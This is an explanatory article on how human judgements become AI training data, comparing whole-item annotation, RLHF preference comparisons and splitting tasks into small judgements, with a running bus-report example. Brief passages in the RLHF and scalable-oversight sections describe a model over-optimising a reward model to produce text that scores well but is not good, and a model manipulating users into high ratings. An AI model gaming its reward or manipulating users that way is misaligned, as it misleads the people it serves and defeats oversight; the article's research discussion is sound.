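# Training AI on small judgements checked by many reviewers

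## How human judgements become training data

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. It can then continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer users' questions. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage called post-training. Much of this stage relies on judgements about text, such as whether an answer is correct, which of two answers is better, or whether a step follows from the ones before it. Contract reviewers supply many of these judgements. They are paid by the task or the hour to judge model outputs or other reviewers' work, and developers usually find them through data vendors, companies that recruit and manage reviewers.

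A developer can use a reviewer's time in three main ways. In conventional data annotation, one person labels a whole item. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare whole outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains a second model to get high scores from the reward model. In the third method, the developer splits the task into small questions, such as whether one claim is true or one step is valid. Several people answer each question, and a rule combines their answers.

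A "micro-judgement" is one narrow question about part of a task, which a person can answer without judging the whole. Researchers have not settled on this term. Depending on the kind of task, they call such a question a microtask, atomic claim, step label or rubric criterion.

One example can illustrate all three methods. Suppose a town council wants to know whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and a language model writes it a report. The report contains 20 checkable claims (such as the price of a bus, its range on one charge and the size of a government grant) and ends with one recommendation, to buy the electric buses. The developer has reviewers available and wants to use this report to improve the model's next one.

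### Labelling the whole item

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) defines annotation broadly, as adding to raw data so that it can serve a later task. This covers labelling (naming the plant in a photograph), evaluation (scoring an essay, or choosing the better of two AI responses) and production (writing a caption). By this definition, RLHF is also a form of annotation. Practitioners often define the term more narrowly. In its short course on training data, AAPOR (2026), the American association of survey researchers, distinguishes annotation, which tends to involve objective tasks such as sorting documents, from the collection of human feedback, which tends to involve subjective ones. In this narrower sense, conventional annotation means that a person looks at an item and gives it a category or a score.

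During training, the model predicts a label for an item, a program compares that prediction with the person's label, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. The process repeats over many thousands of items.

The reviewer reads the whole bus report and answers one question, such as "Is this report accurate?" or "How good is it, from 1 to 7?" The developer can use these labels to train a model that grades new reports, or to choose which reports a model should learn to imitate. If two of the report's 20 claims are false, the reviewer may well answer "not accurate", but the label will not record which two.

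In the basic form of annotation, one person labels each item, but teams often collect several labels and keep the majority answer, sometimes called a "silver label". A "gold label" is one that the team treats as the truth, often because an expert supplied it. Teams can also test reviewers by hiding items with known answers, called gold questions, among the real ones. Pooling the answers of non-experts is not new. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2004 that gathered labels from web users through games, and work from 2008 that combined non-expert judgements on language tasks. The paper also names an assumption behind crowdsourcing, that workers' answers are independent of one another. The size of the question, rather than the use of many reviewers by itself, therefore sets the third method apart from conventional annotation.

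### Comparing whole outputs

RLHF uses people's preferences because nobody can write down a formula for a good report, but people can say which of two reports they prefer. A judgement that one whole output is better than another is called a preference comparison. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the first model against the reward model.

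The best-known early version is InstructGPT, a set of models from OpenAI. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts (the text a user gives the model), and the team used about 13,000 prompts to train GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so four outputs give six comparisons and nine give 36.

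Those comparisons trained the reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, r. The difference between two outputs' numbers gives the predicted chance that a reviewer prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a reviewer chooses A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and with two points it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the reviewers' actual choices more likely under these predictions. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten to every score would not change any prediction.

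In the third step, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, for which the team collected no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty when the model drifted too far from its starting point. The reward model only approximates what the reviewers wanted, so a model that optimises hard enough against it can end up writing text that scores well but is not good.

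Under this method, the developer has the model write two bus reports, and the reviewer says which is better. Reviewers often answer on a scale, and Lambert gives a five-point example that runs from "A much better", through a tie, to "B much better". Developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training on it. The winning report may still be incorrect, since a report with two false claims can beat one with five. A reviewer may also prefer the one with five because it reads better or recommends the right thing.

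RLHF is now one of several post-training methods. Lambert describes it alongside instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer to a mathematics problem or runs its code. No such program can check a recommendation about buses.

### Splitting the task

Decomposition means splitting a task into parts that people can do or judge separately. Aggregation is the rule for combining their answers, and it is applied twice. The first step combines several reviewers' answers to the same question into one, for example by majority vote. The second combines the answers on all the parts into one label or score for the whole.

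Fact-checking is the closest match to the bus report. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) broke biographies written by language models into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information. A language model drafted the split and human annotators corrected it. A different group of annotators then checked each fact against Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. The team weighted every fact equally and assumed that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, which is why they chose biographies rather than, say, opinion columns. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) adds a step by splitting each response into sentences and then each sentence into atomic claims, so that an annotator faces one to five claims at a time.

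For the bus report, a reviewer answers a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the manufacturer's price list support the claim that one bus costs this much?", instead of reading for an overall impression. Three reviewers might each answer this question about claim 7, and if two say yes, the claim counts as supported. If 18 of the 20 claims are supported, the report scores 0.9. The recommendation is not one of the 20 claims, so it needs its own question, such as whether it follows from them. In practice, the number of people who answer each question varies a good deal. Min and colleagues, for example, gave a second annotator only a tenth of their data.

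Unlike FActScore, which measures models, step labels are used directly as training data. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of a model's solution to a mathematics problem as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The training set holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The team used these to train a reward model that estimates the probability that each step is correct, and multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution. They call training on judgements of each step process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which judges only the final result. They used the reward model to pick the best of many solutions, and deliberately did not use it to train the model that wrote them.

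For open-ended work, the usual unit is a criterion from a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do, often with weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt its own rubric of 7 to 20 items. In one version, each criterion gets a yes or no, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the weight of all the criteria. An essential criterion weighs 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Suppose the bus report's rubric has three criteria: it states the purchase price correctly (essential), compares costs over the life of the bus (important) and names the grant (optional). A report that meets the first and third earns (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0, or 0.65. This reward replaces the reward model's score in reinforcement learning.

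*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) distinguishes the criteria in this procedure, which determine what gets checked, from the aggregation rule, which determines how the verdicts become a reward. A developer can keep the same criteria and change the rule, for instance by requiring an answer to meet a whole group of criteria before it earns any credit for the group. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) reports that in current rubric training, each criterion is usually checked by a model judge, a language model that marks outputs in place of a human reviewer. A developer can therefore use small judgements without using human judgements, and vice versa.

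| Method | Unit judged | Who judges it | What the answer records | How it enters training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional annotation | One whole item | One person, sometimes several with a majority vote | A category or score for the item | As the target a model learns to predict |
| RLHF | Two or more whole outputs | A person who sees them side by side | Which output is better | Through a reward model, whose scores train a second model |
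| Small judgements | One claim, step or criterion | Several people, or a model judge | Whether that part passes | After aggregation, as labels for a reward model or as the reward itself |

### Measuring agreement

When several people answer the same question, the obvious check is how often they give the same answer. This is inter-rater agreement. The raw percentage flatters reviewers, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

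kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) works through an example in which two obstetricians each classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. The same numbers can describe two reviewers who each check 20 claims in a bus report. Reviewer A marks 6 claims as false, and Reviewer B marks the same 6 and 3 more, so they agree on 17 claims, or 85%. If each had answered at random at the same rates, they would both have said "false" 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of the time and both "true" 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5% of the time, for a total chance agreement of 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

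The correction for chance lowers the score more when one answer is rare. If two reviewers check a better report of 20 claims, and each marks two as false but only one of those is the same, they agree on 18 claims, or 90%. Chance alone would give 82%, so kappa falls to 0.44. This matters a good deal for small judgements, because most claims in a decent report are true.

Krippendorff's alpha serves a similar purpose and is interpreted in much the same way. It estimates chance agreement from the pooled answers of all reviewers instead of from each reviewer's own rate, and it adjusts for small samples. It also works with any number of reviewers and with skipped questions, which makes it convenient for large projects. Social scientists conventionally rely on data with an alpha of 0.80 or more and draw only tentative conclusions from data between about 0.67 and 0.80. Harvey and colleagues point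 out that nobody has established what a good value is. They also warn that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, since annotators can share a misunderstanding. For example, three reviewers who consult the same out-of-date price list can all give the same wrong price for a bus.

### Four questions in dispute

Some people would split the bus report into its claims, some would have a reviewer judge it whole, and some would have a model do most of the checking. They disagree partly about whether small judgements are more reliable. A reviewer can look up a price, but the answer to "Is this a good report?" depends partly on taste. However, a reviewer who sees only one claim may not know enough about the rest of the report to tell what the claim means.

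Combining reviewers' judgements by majority vote can remove a careless answer. But adding up the marks can hide the one false claim on which the recommendation depends, and the recommendation can be bad advice even if all 20 claims are true.

Finer judgements may make labels more accurate without training a better model, and more accurate labels are worth paying for only if the model improves. Twenty verdicts on a report carry more information than one, but they also train the model to meet 20 specific criteria, and a report could meet all of them without being what the council needed.

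Finally, all three methods can depend on contract reviewers to read carefully and answer honestly. These reviewers often work under time pressure for modest pay, and they could now paste the question into a chatbot. The less a developer can count on careful, honest answers, the stronger the argument for openly using a model judge, provided that the model's mistakes are easier to find and correct.

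## The case for splitting tasks into small judgements

Few people could properly check the whole bus report, because they would need to know about vehicle prices, batteries and grant rules, and have the patience to read every line. Many more could check one of its quoted prices against a price list. Supporters of splitting argue that small questions need less skill, and that mistakes are easier to locate when each answer concerns a single claim. Experts, who are scarce, can then spend their time on the parts that need them. The most ambitious supporters hope that splitting will let people oversee work too large for any one of them to read or understand.

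### Pooling non-experts' answers

Much of the early confidence in cheap labels comes from *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008). Snow, O'Connor and colleagues compared experts' labels with labels they bought on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market where people do small tasks for small payments. They chose five language tasks and collected ten answers to each question. Workers either picked from a short list of answers or gave a number within a fixed range.

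In the most detailed test, workers rated 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions. Six experts had already rated the same headlines. The team scored each rater by how closely their ratings correlated with the experts' average, where 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 means no relationship. Across the six emotions, a single expert scored 0.58 on average and a single worker 0.42. Averaging four workers' ratings raised the score to 0.59, slightly better than one expert.

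The number of workers needed to match one expert varied by emotion. Two were enough for anger, disgust or sadness, but surprise took nine. For fear, even ten workers together fell short of one expert (0.69 against 0.71). The 7,000 ratings cost $2 in total.

Two other tasks gave similar results. When ten workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, their majority vote matched the official answer 89.7% of the time, while experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of such items. Workers also chose which of three meanings "president" had in 177 passages. Their majority disagreed with the expert label only once, by nine votes to one, and in that case the expert label had wrongly classed the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

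Some workers were much more careful than others, so Snow and colleagues also tried weighting votes by each worker's reliability, which they estimated using items with known answers. A worker who did better than chance got a positive weight, one who guessed got zero weight, and one who was usually wrong got a negative weight. This raised accuracy by about 4% on the sentence task.

These results support pooling more directly than splitting. The headlines and sentence pairs were already short, and nobody had cut them out of a larger task. The closest example of splitting was a task about the order of events. An earlier project had asked experts to choose among 14 time relations, such as "before", "during" and "includes", and the experts agreed with each other 77% of the time. Snow and colleagues kept only the pairs of verbs that the experts had labelled "before" or "after", and asked workers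 which event came first. The majority of ten workers matched the expert label 94% of the time. The narrower question probably helped, but the selection also removed many of the awkward cases, and the team had no figure for expert agreement on the easier version.

### Find, fix and verify

Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) split up a larger task. *Soylent* describes their system, which connected Microsoft Word to Mechanical Turk so that a writer could select a passage and pay strangers to shorten or proofread it. When they gave workers open-ended editing jobs, roughly 30% of the results were poor. Some workers did as little as possible, including one who inserted a single character into a paragraph full of errors. Others did too much, including one who replaced an adjective with a string of ten synonyms.

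The team responded by dividing the work into stages, a method they called Find-Fix-Verify. To shorten a paragraph, it works as follows:

1. In the Find stage, ten workers read the paragraph and mark passages that could be shorter. The system keeps any passage that at least 20% of them marked, so two out of ten are enough.
2. In the Fix stage, five workers see the whole paragraph with one of those passages highlighted. They can edit only the highlighted passage, and they also vote on whether to delete it altogether.
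3. In the Verify stage, five workers who took no part in the fixing look through the rewrites. They flag any that contain language errors or change the meaning, and a majority vote removes the bad ones.

A worker who had to both find and fix a problem would tend to choose the easiest one, leaving the harder ones unfixed. With separate stages, the system can assign workers to problems they would have ignored. It can also group competing edits for the same problem and offer the writer a choice between them. Bernstein and colleagues added the last stage, in which workers judge the suggestions, because in their experience workers were better at judging suggestions than at writing them.

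The method cut five test documents to between 78% and 90% of their original length, at an average cost of $1.41 per paragraph. Workers typically spent about two minutes in total on each shortening, but the writer waited around 18 minutes for them to accept the tasks. In a separate proofreading test, workers found 33 of 49 errors and corrected 29 of them. Word's checker found 15 errors, including 7 the workers missed, so together they found 82%.

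A developer could check the bus report in much the same way. Ten reviewers would mark doubtful claims, a few others would look up each marked claim and propose a correction, and a third group would check the corrections. The developer would then know which sentence was wrong and what should replace it. The step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected offer a similar benefit in mathematics.

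However, 37 of the 126 suggested shortenings were ungrammatical, and the final Verify stage caught only 19 of these. It also rejected 15 grammatical ones. Some edits were reasonable separately but clashed when the system combined them. In one technical sentence, a worker cut a phrase while another, working on a different passage, cut the matching words in brackets. Both could see the original paragraph but not each other's edits.

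### Partition, map and reduce

Soylent's designers decided in advance how to divide the work. CrowdForge, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University presented in 2011, leaves part of that decision to the workers. It borrows its structure from MapReduce, a method for splitting a large computation across many computers. In a "partition" task, a worker divides the job into parts. In a "map" task, one or more workers carry out the same small operation on each part. A "reduce" task merges the results.

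The team tried this by producing short encyclopedia articles about New York City. One worker wrote an outline with headings such as "History" and "Geography". For each heading, the system created tasks in which several workers each contributed one fact and a link to its source. Another worker turned the facts under a heading into a paragraph, and the system joined the paragraphs. The researchers separated fact-finding from writing because they thought doing both was too much to ask of someone earning a few cents per task.

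The five articles took about 36 tasks each and cost $3.26 on average. For comparison, the team paid eight people $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. Other workers gave the group articles an average of 4.01 out of five and the individual ones 3.75, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05) in a small test on a single subject. The Simple English Wikipedia entry scored 3.95. The group articles also varied less in quality, so there were fewer bad ones.

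Splitting made it possible to complete some jobs that workers refused to do alone. The researchers had workers build a table comparing family cars. One person chose the criteria, another chose the cars and others filled in the cells. The table took 54 tasks and cost $3.70. No worker would produce a similar table alone, even for more than the whole group had earned.

For the bus report, someone doing the partition task would list the claims and decide what else needs checking. In the map tasks, several reviewers would check each item, and in the reduce task, someone would write an overall verdict from their answers. The first step matters most, because nobody will check a claim that is missing from the list. In one of the New York articles, a poor outline damaged everything that followed. The researchers later asked workers to combine the best elements of three outlines into one, and judges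 preferred a combined outline to an original in 61% of comparisons.

Their hardest test was to turn a scientific paper into a news story. The paper described an experiment on an artificial music market, and one of its main findings was that nobody could reliably predict which songs would become popular. Workers struggled with the full paper, but did better when they received only its abstract and an example of a good opening. A professional journalist was impressed by how many of the openings captured the news, but none mentioned the unpredictability. The paper's first author pointed out that many professional reporters had missed it too, so splitting may not be to blame. The team also accepted that its approach would fail on tasks that do not divide into small, fairly independent pieces.

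### Overseeing work too large for one person

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, brought the idea into AI safety, the field concerned with preventing AI systems from doing harm. They wanted a way to train models on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. One of their examples, choosing between two designs for a public transit system, is very close to the bus report. A model that imitates people's judgements may do badly, because those judgements may be far from the best available. Waiting to see how each system turned out would take about ten years for each data point. Training on a convenient substitute, such as user satisfaction, might teach the model to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

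Their proposal, iterated amplification, trains a model on answers that a person produces with the model's help. They call the person H, the model X, and the two working together Amplify^H(X). The training combines four processes, which run at the same time:

1. H receives a question and thinks of a useful sub-question. X answers it, and H asks another. After a fixed number of these, H writes an answer to the original question.
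2. A second model, H′, learns to imitate H's part in this, which means choosing sub-questions and combining the answers.
3. H′ and X answer many more questions together, so that H does not have to take part each time.
4. X learns to give the resulting answers directly, without any sub-questions.

At first X's answers are useless, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy H's answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X to answer, and X learns those answers as well. If this continues to work, X ends up approximating a very large team of copies of H. X doesn't have to solve problems the way H splits them, because the splitting is only used to produce training data.

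For the transit system, H might ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The cost question divides into construction, maintenance and disruption, and the maintenance question might lead to a search for comparable projects. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh a cheaper system against a more reliable one. Christiano and colleagues hoped that X would learn these value judgements from how H combines the answers.

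Splitting a task can be useful even if it is inefficient. If H and ten copies of X can do slightly better than one copy alone, X can learn from their answers. H could also answer a question about a hundred-page design document without reading it all, by looking at small parts as needed and splitting the question until each piece depended on only a few facts.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a shorter account for general readers, says that splitting tasks works only if people can divide a piece of the task into clear smaller components and do very small instances of the task themselves. To protect a computer network, for example, a person might ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. At the lowest level, a person might judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The question about interactions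 is easy to forget, and a reviewer who sees only servers or only routers would not raise it.

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification only on five toy algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the human. In one task, the model was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would land after many shuffles. The program split a question about 40 shuffles into two questions about 20. Amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed at most tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. These results show that training can be stable when nobody supplies the final answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.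 The research organisation Ought studied that question in experiments with human participants.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that existing schemes for splitting tasks into small judgements assume one person can give a clear and correct judgement on every part. In difficult research, experts will disagree about some of the parts, such as how much weight to give an experiment. Splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true of AI safety research.

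In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) ask less of each person. They consider problems that cross several specialities, so that no single expert can identify the right answer. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions, each with four possible diagnoses from different fields. For each question, the developer picks a specialist from one of the four fields at random and asks only whether the diagnosis in that field is correct.

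A "no" rules out one option, and the developer can estimate the model's accuracy from many such answers. When the model is right, it never chooses the option that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, it has a one-in-three chance of choosing it, because the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the three wrong options. If K is the number of options and q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out one, then:

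estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options and a q of 0.9, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Each "no" carries less information than a correct answer would, so at 70% accuracy, matching the precision of ordinary labels takes about 3.9 times as many. The method also needs a fixed list of options, one per speciality, that includes the right answer, and a recommendation about buses doesn't come with such a list.

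### When splitting saves effort

Even when people can answer the small questions, splitting may take more work than it saves. Gandhi and Strubell (2026), in *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation*, offer a model of the effort involved. For each sub-task, they add up four quantities, each multiplied by a weight that reflects how much it burdens a particular annotator:

effort = w₁ × new entities + w₂ × output space + w₃ × input + w₄ × label set

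The new entities are the people, objects or concepts that the annotator has to identify for the first time. The output space is the number of different annotations they could give. The input is the material they have to read, and the label set is the list of categories they have to keep in mind. A developer should split the task if the total effort across all sub-tasks is no higher than the effort of doing everything in one pass.

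The first example is named-entity annotation, in which a person marks every name in a text and gives it a type, such as person, organisation or place. A name could be any unbroken run of words, and a 100-word paragraph contains 5,050 such runs. Each run could have one of three types or not be a name, so there are 4^5,050 possible annotations, a number with about 3,000 digits.

Now suppose the annotator first clicks somewhere on each name and chooses its type, then sets the name's boundaries as a separate task. Each of the 600 characters can have one of three types or none, so there are 4^600 possibilities, a number with about 360 digits. If the paragraph has ten names and none is longer than 30 characters, the boundaries add at most 465 possibilities per name, or 4,650 in total. The output space is far smaller, and the annotator still identifies the same ten entities. The amount of reading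 increases because someone has to reread the text around each name.

How much this split reduces the output space depends on the length of the text. A sentence of ten words and 60 characters has only 55 possible runs of words, fewer than its characters, so the split would not reduce the output space at all. The size of the output space is also only a proxy for difficulty, since nobody considers every possible annotation of a paragraph. Gandhi and Strubell assume that a large output space makes the task harder for most annotators, and cite earlier studies in support, but they do not measure the weights. They also leave out how ambiguous the text or the categories are.

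Splitting can still help because the developer can give each part to a different annotator. Gandhi and Strubell suggest testing every available person and model on a sample of each sub-task, then choosing the cheapest one that meets the required standard. They would usually keep the strongest annotator for finding the entities, because every later step depends on that step. Setting boundaries is easier to hand over, and a model could learn it from as few as 100 to 200 example sentences. In a companion study, *Decomposing Unitization and Typing for Efficient and Consistent Span-Bound Concept Annotation*, Gandhi, Bada and Strubell (2026) found that annotators agreed more when a model set the boundaries. Measuring agreement separately for each part also helps the developer see whether people disagree about where a name ends or about what it refers to.

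The timing evidence comes from coreference, the task of marking every mention of a person or thing and linking those that refer to the same one, such as "the patient" and "she". Linking greatly increases the number of possible outputs, since even ten mentions can be sorted into three groups in 9,330 ways. *Annotating Mentions Alone Enables Efficient Domain Adaptation for Coreference Resolution* (Gandhi, Field and Strubell, 2022) reports timings for seven annotators who worked on 28 medical documents. Marking the mentions took an average of 476 seconds per document, while the full task took 881 seconds, or 1.85 times as long. For the longest documents, the full task took twice as long as marking alone.

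This compares marking mentions with doing the whole task. The team did not time linking separately, so we can't know from this experiment whether two separate passes would take less time than one combined pass. Splitting the task did save effort in another way, because the developer could skip linking. A model that had already learned coreference from other kinds of text could adapt to a new field using marked mentions alone. For the same annotation time, this improved the model's average score by 7% to 14% compared with training on full annotations.

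The main objection is that every extra question may require someone to read the same text again. Gandhi and Strubell give an example in which the annotator, instead of choosing a type for each name, answers separate yes-or-no questions about whether it is a person, an organisation or a place. In the paragraph with ten names, that makes 30 questions after the names' boundaries have been marked. The output space is still smaller than in the original task, but annotators must keep rereading the same context. If rereading takes enough effort compared with choosing among outputs, the developer should leave the task whole. Gandhi and Strubell expect this to be uncommon in complex annotation, because the output space usually grows much faster than the amount of reading, but they did not test the over-split version.

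Their example matters for rubrics, which also ask many yes-or-no questions about one piece of text. If a developer sent each of 20 criteria to three different people, and each person saw only one criterion, the bus report could need 60 readings. One reviewer answering all 20 questions in one sitting would read it once, but the developer would lose the independent answers. The model does not show which is better, partly because it leaves out any effort people may save when questions are simpler. Gandhi and Strubell also leave open how much splitting reduces the human work of validation, which is checking that the annotations are good enough to use.

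## The case for judging whole outputs

Suppose all 20 claims in the bus report are true, but the report spends four pages on the government grant and one sentence on how far the buses can travel in winter. A council that relied on it might buy buses that can't finish their routes. A reviewer has to read the whole report to notice the imbalance between topics, to check whether the sections agree with each other, and to judge whether the recommendation is sound given the rest of the report.

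Supporters of splitting could add a criterion for each of these, such as "covers the main risks in proportion to their size". But to apply such a criterion, the reviewer has to read the whole report and weigh its parts against each other, which is the work that splitting was supposed to avoid.

A deeper objection is that people can't list everything they value. An experienced transport planner may quickly see that one report is better than another and still struggle to explain why, so any rubric she wrote would leave out part of what she noticed. Kelly (2021), in *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?*, notes that the essence of a good performance in school exams can similarly be hard to put into words, and that whoever writes the rubric decides what "good" means for everybody else. Reviewers who compare two whole reports only have to say which one they would rather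 the council received, without first agreeing on a list of criteria.

### From comparisons to scores

One comparison shows only which report won. To rank many reports, developers usually combine the results with the Bradley-Terry model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It uses the same formula that InstructGPT's reward model used to turn a difference between two scores into a chance of winning. Here the calculation runs the other way, from wins and losses to scores. If P is the chance that A beats B, and ln is the natural logarithm, then:

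r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose reviewers compare reports A and B 20 times, and A wins 15. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's score is ln 3, or 1.10, above B's. They also compare B with a third report, C, 30 times, and B wins 20. Those odds are 2 to 1, so B's score is ln 2, or 0.69, above C's. If C's score is set at 0, B's is 0.69 and A's is 1.79. Nobody has compared A with C, but the model predicts that A would win about 86% of the time. When every report has been compared with several others, scores rarely match all the results exactly, so a computer finds the scores that make the reviewers' actual choices most likely. The model assumes that quality lies on a single scale, so it cannot represent reviewers who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

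A choice between two reports carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, while separate verdicts on 20 claims could carry up to 20 bits. Both carry less when the answers are predictable. For example, the choice between two reports carries about 0.81 bits if one of them wins three times out of four.

The choice also doesn't show where the losing report went wrong. A reward model can learn that reports with wrong prices tend to lose, but only from many comparisons in which other features of the reports vary.

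### A test with lawyers

It is hard to test whether comparisons or rubrics measure quality better, because each method defines quality differently. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore created the differences in quality themselves. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write answers at three levels for 30 legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause to favour a client. They asked it for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six dimensions, including analytical depth, judgement and nuance. For each task they attempted, the 51 participating lawyers either scored three answers against an expert's rubric or compared the same kinds of answers in pairs.

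In single comparisons, the lawyers chose the answer that was meant to be better 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores put that answer ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%. Pooling judgements widened the gap. With about 17 comparisons per pair of levels on each task, the resulting order had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, against 0.15 for pooled rubric scores. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for a rubric. The rubrics did badly partly because answers from different levels earned the same points on about three-quarters of the individual criteria.

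However, the better answers were also longer. Yang and colleagues collected 300 further comparisons after reversing which answer was longer, and estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. If that share applied to all the comparisons, the remaining advantage would give a success rate of about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%. The rubric scores may have benefited from length too, and a longer legal memo can be better because it covers more exceptions. The choice of dimensions may also have favoured comparison, since the model had varied broad qualities, such as nuance, that the rubrics weren't written to measure. The study is good evidence that these rubrics missed differences lawyers could see, but weaker evidence that any rubric would.

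### Comparative judgement in schools

Education researchers have studied the same choice for much longer. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested that people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they rate one alone. His idea led to comparative judgement, in which examiners choose the better essay in each pair and a statistical model turns their choices into scores. No More Marking, a company that sells these assessments, says in *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* that it has used the method on nearly 3 million pieces of writing since 2017.

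Examiners can make these choices without a detailed mark scheme. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, told examiners that "gut reaction/instinct is fine" and that they didn't have to justify their decisions, but also asked them to keep in mind what the exam was meant to assess. In Holmes, Black and Morin's *Rank ordering versus marking*, a study by England's exam regulator, senior examiners wrote a description of a good history answer before anyone compared answers. Marking, ranking and paired comparison then produced very similar orders. Examiners can compare answers without using points and weights, but those in these studies still shared an idea of what they were looking for.

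Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, asked whether comparative judgement succeeds because examiners compare essays. One group of examiners had compared 150 English essays in pairs, and the 17 examiners in another group had each marked them separately. Benton and Gallacher judged each set of scores by its correlation with the same students' English coursework marks. The correlation was 0.57 for scores from comparisons and 0.48 for a single examiner's marks.

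They then created artificial comparisons from the ordinary marks. For each pair in the real study, they took one examiner's marks for the two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. The resulting scores reached 0.56, almost the same as the real comparisons, so putting two essays side by side had added very little. The benefit came from pooling about 13 judgements per essay and from a statistical model that removed differences in how strict the examiners were. The comparisons took about 23 minutes of examiners' time per essay, roughly as long as marking it three times, but predicted coursework marks only about as well as the average of two ordinary marks.

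This is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' results, where pooled rubric scores did badly. The exam's mark scheme may have suited its task better. Mark schemes for these exams describe broad qualities, such as how well a student varies their sentences, while the legal rubrics awarded or deducted points for many specific features. If that explains the difference, how people write the criteria matters more than whether reviewers compare or score.

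Kelly, who works for the exam board AQA, doubts that comparison could replace marking in national exams. For one English qualification with over a million scripts, she estimates that comparing them would take 1.25 million hours, and that examiners who now work about 15 hours a week would need to work 55. Students would also find it hard to appeal, because nobody could tell them why they got their mark, except that judges had preferred other people's work. AI developers also need reasons, so that they know what to fix in a model.

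### When the work changes along the way

Splitting a task also commits people to a plan before anyone has done the work. *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) argues that fixed workflows constrain complex work because they cannot adapt when the work changes. Suppose a reviewer checking the grant in the bus report discovers that the government has just cancelled it. Running costs now matter more, and someone should find out whether the council can borrow the money. If the reviewer's only task is to mark claim 7 true or false, they can't raise either issue.

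Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, from the same group, proposed an alternative in *Flash Organizations*. They argue that workflows made of small tasks suit only goals simple and modular enough for someone to plan every step in advance. Their system organises online workers into roles, teams and hierarchies so that they can change how they coordinate as the work develops.

*Argonaut* (Haas, Ansel and colleagues, 2015) describes a commercial system that kept tasks large but still checked the results. It mainly turned price lists from small businesses' websites, such as restaurant menus, into structured data. Menus are awkward to split because a price may apply to a whole section, so someone who sees only one dish may not know what it costs. One worker therefore handled the entire list, usually in less than an hour. From their business records, the team estimated that this cost much less than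 paying several people to answer each of the hundreds of small questions a menu could produce.

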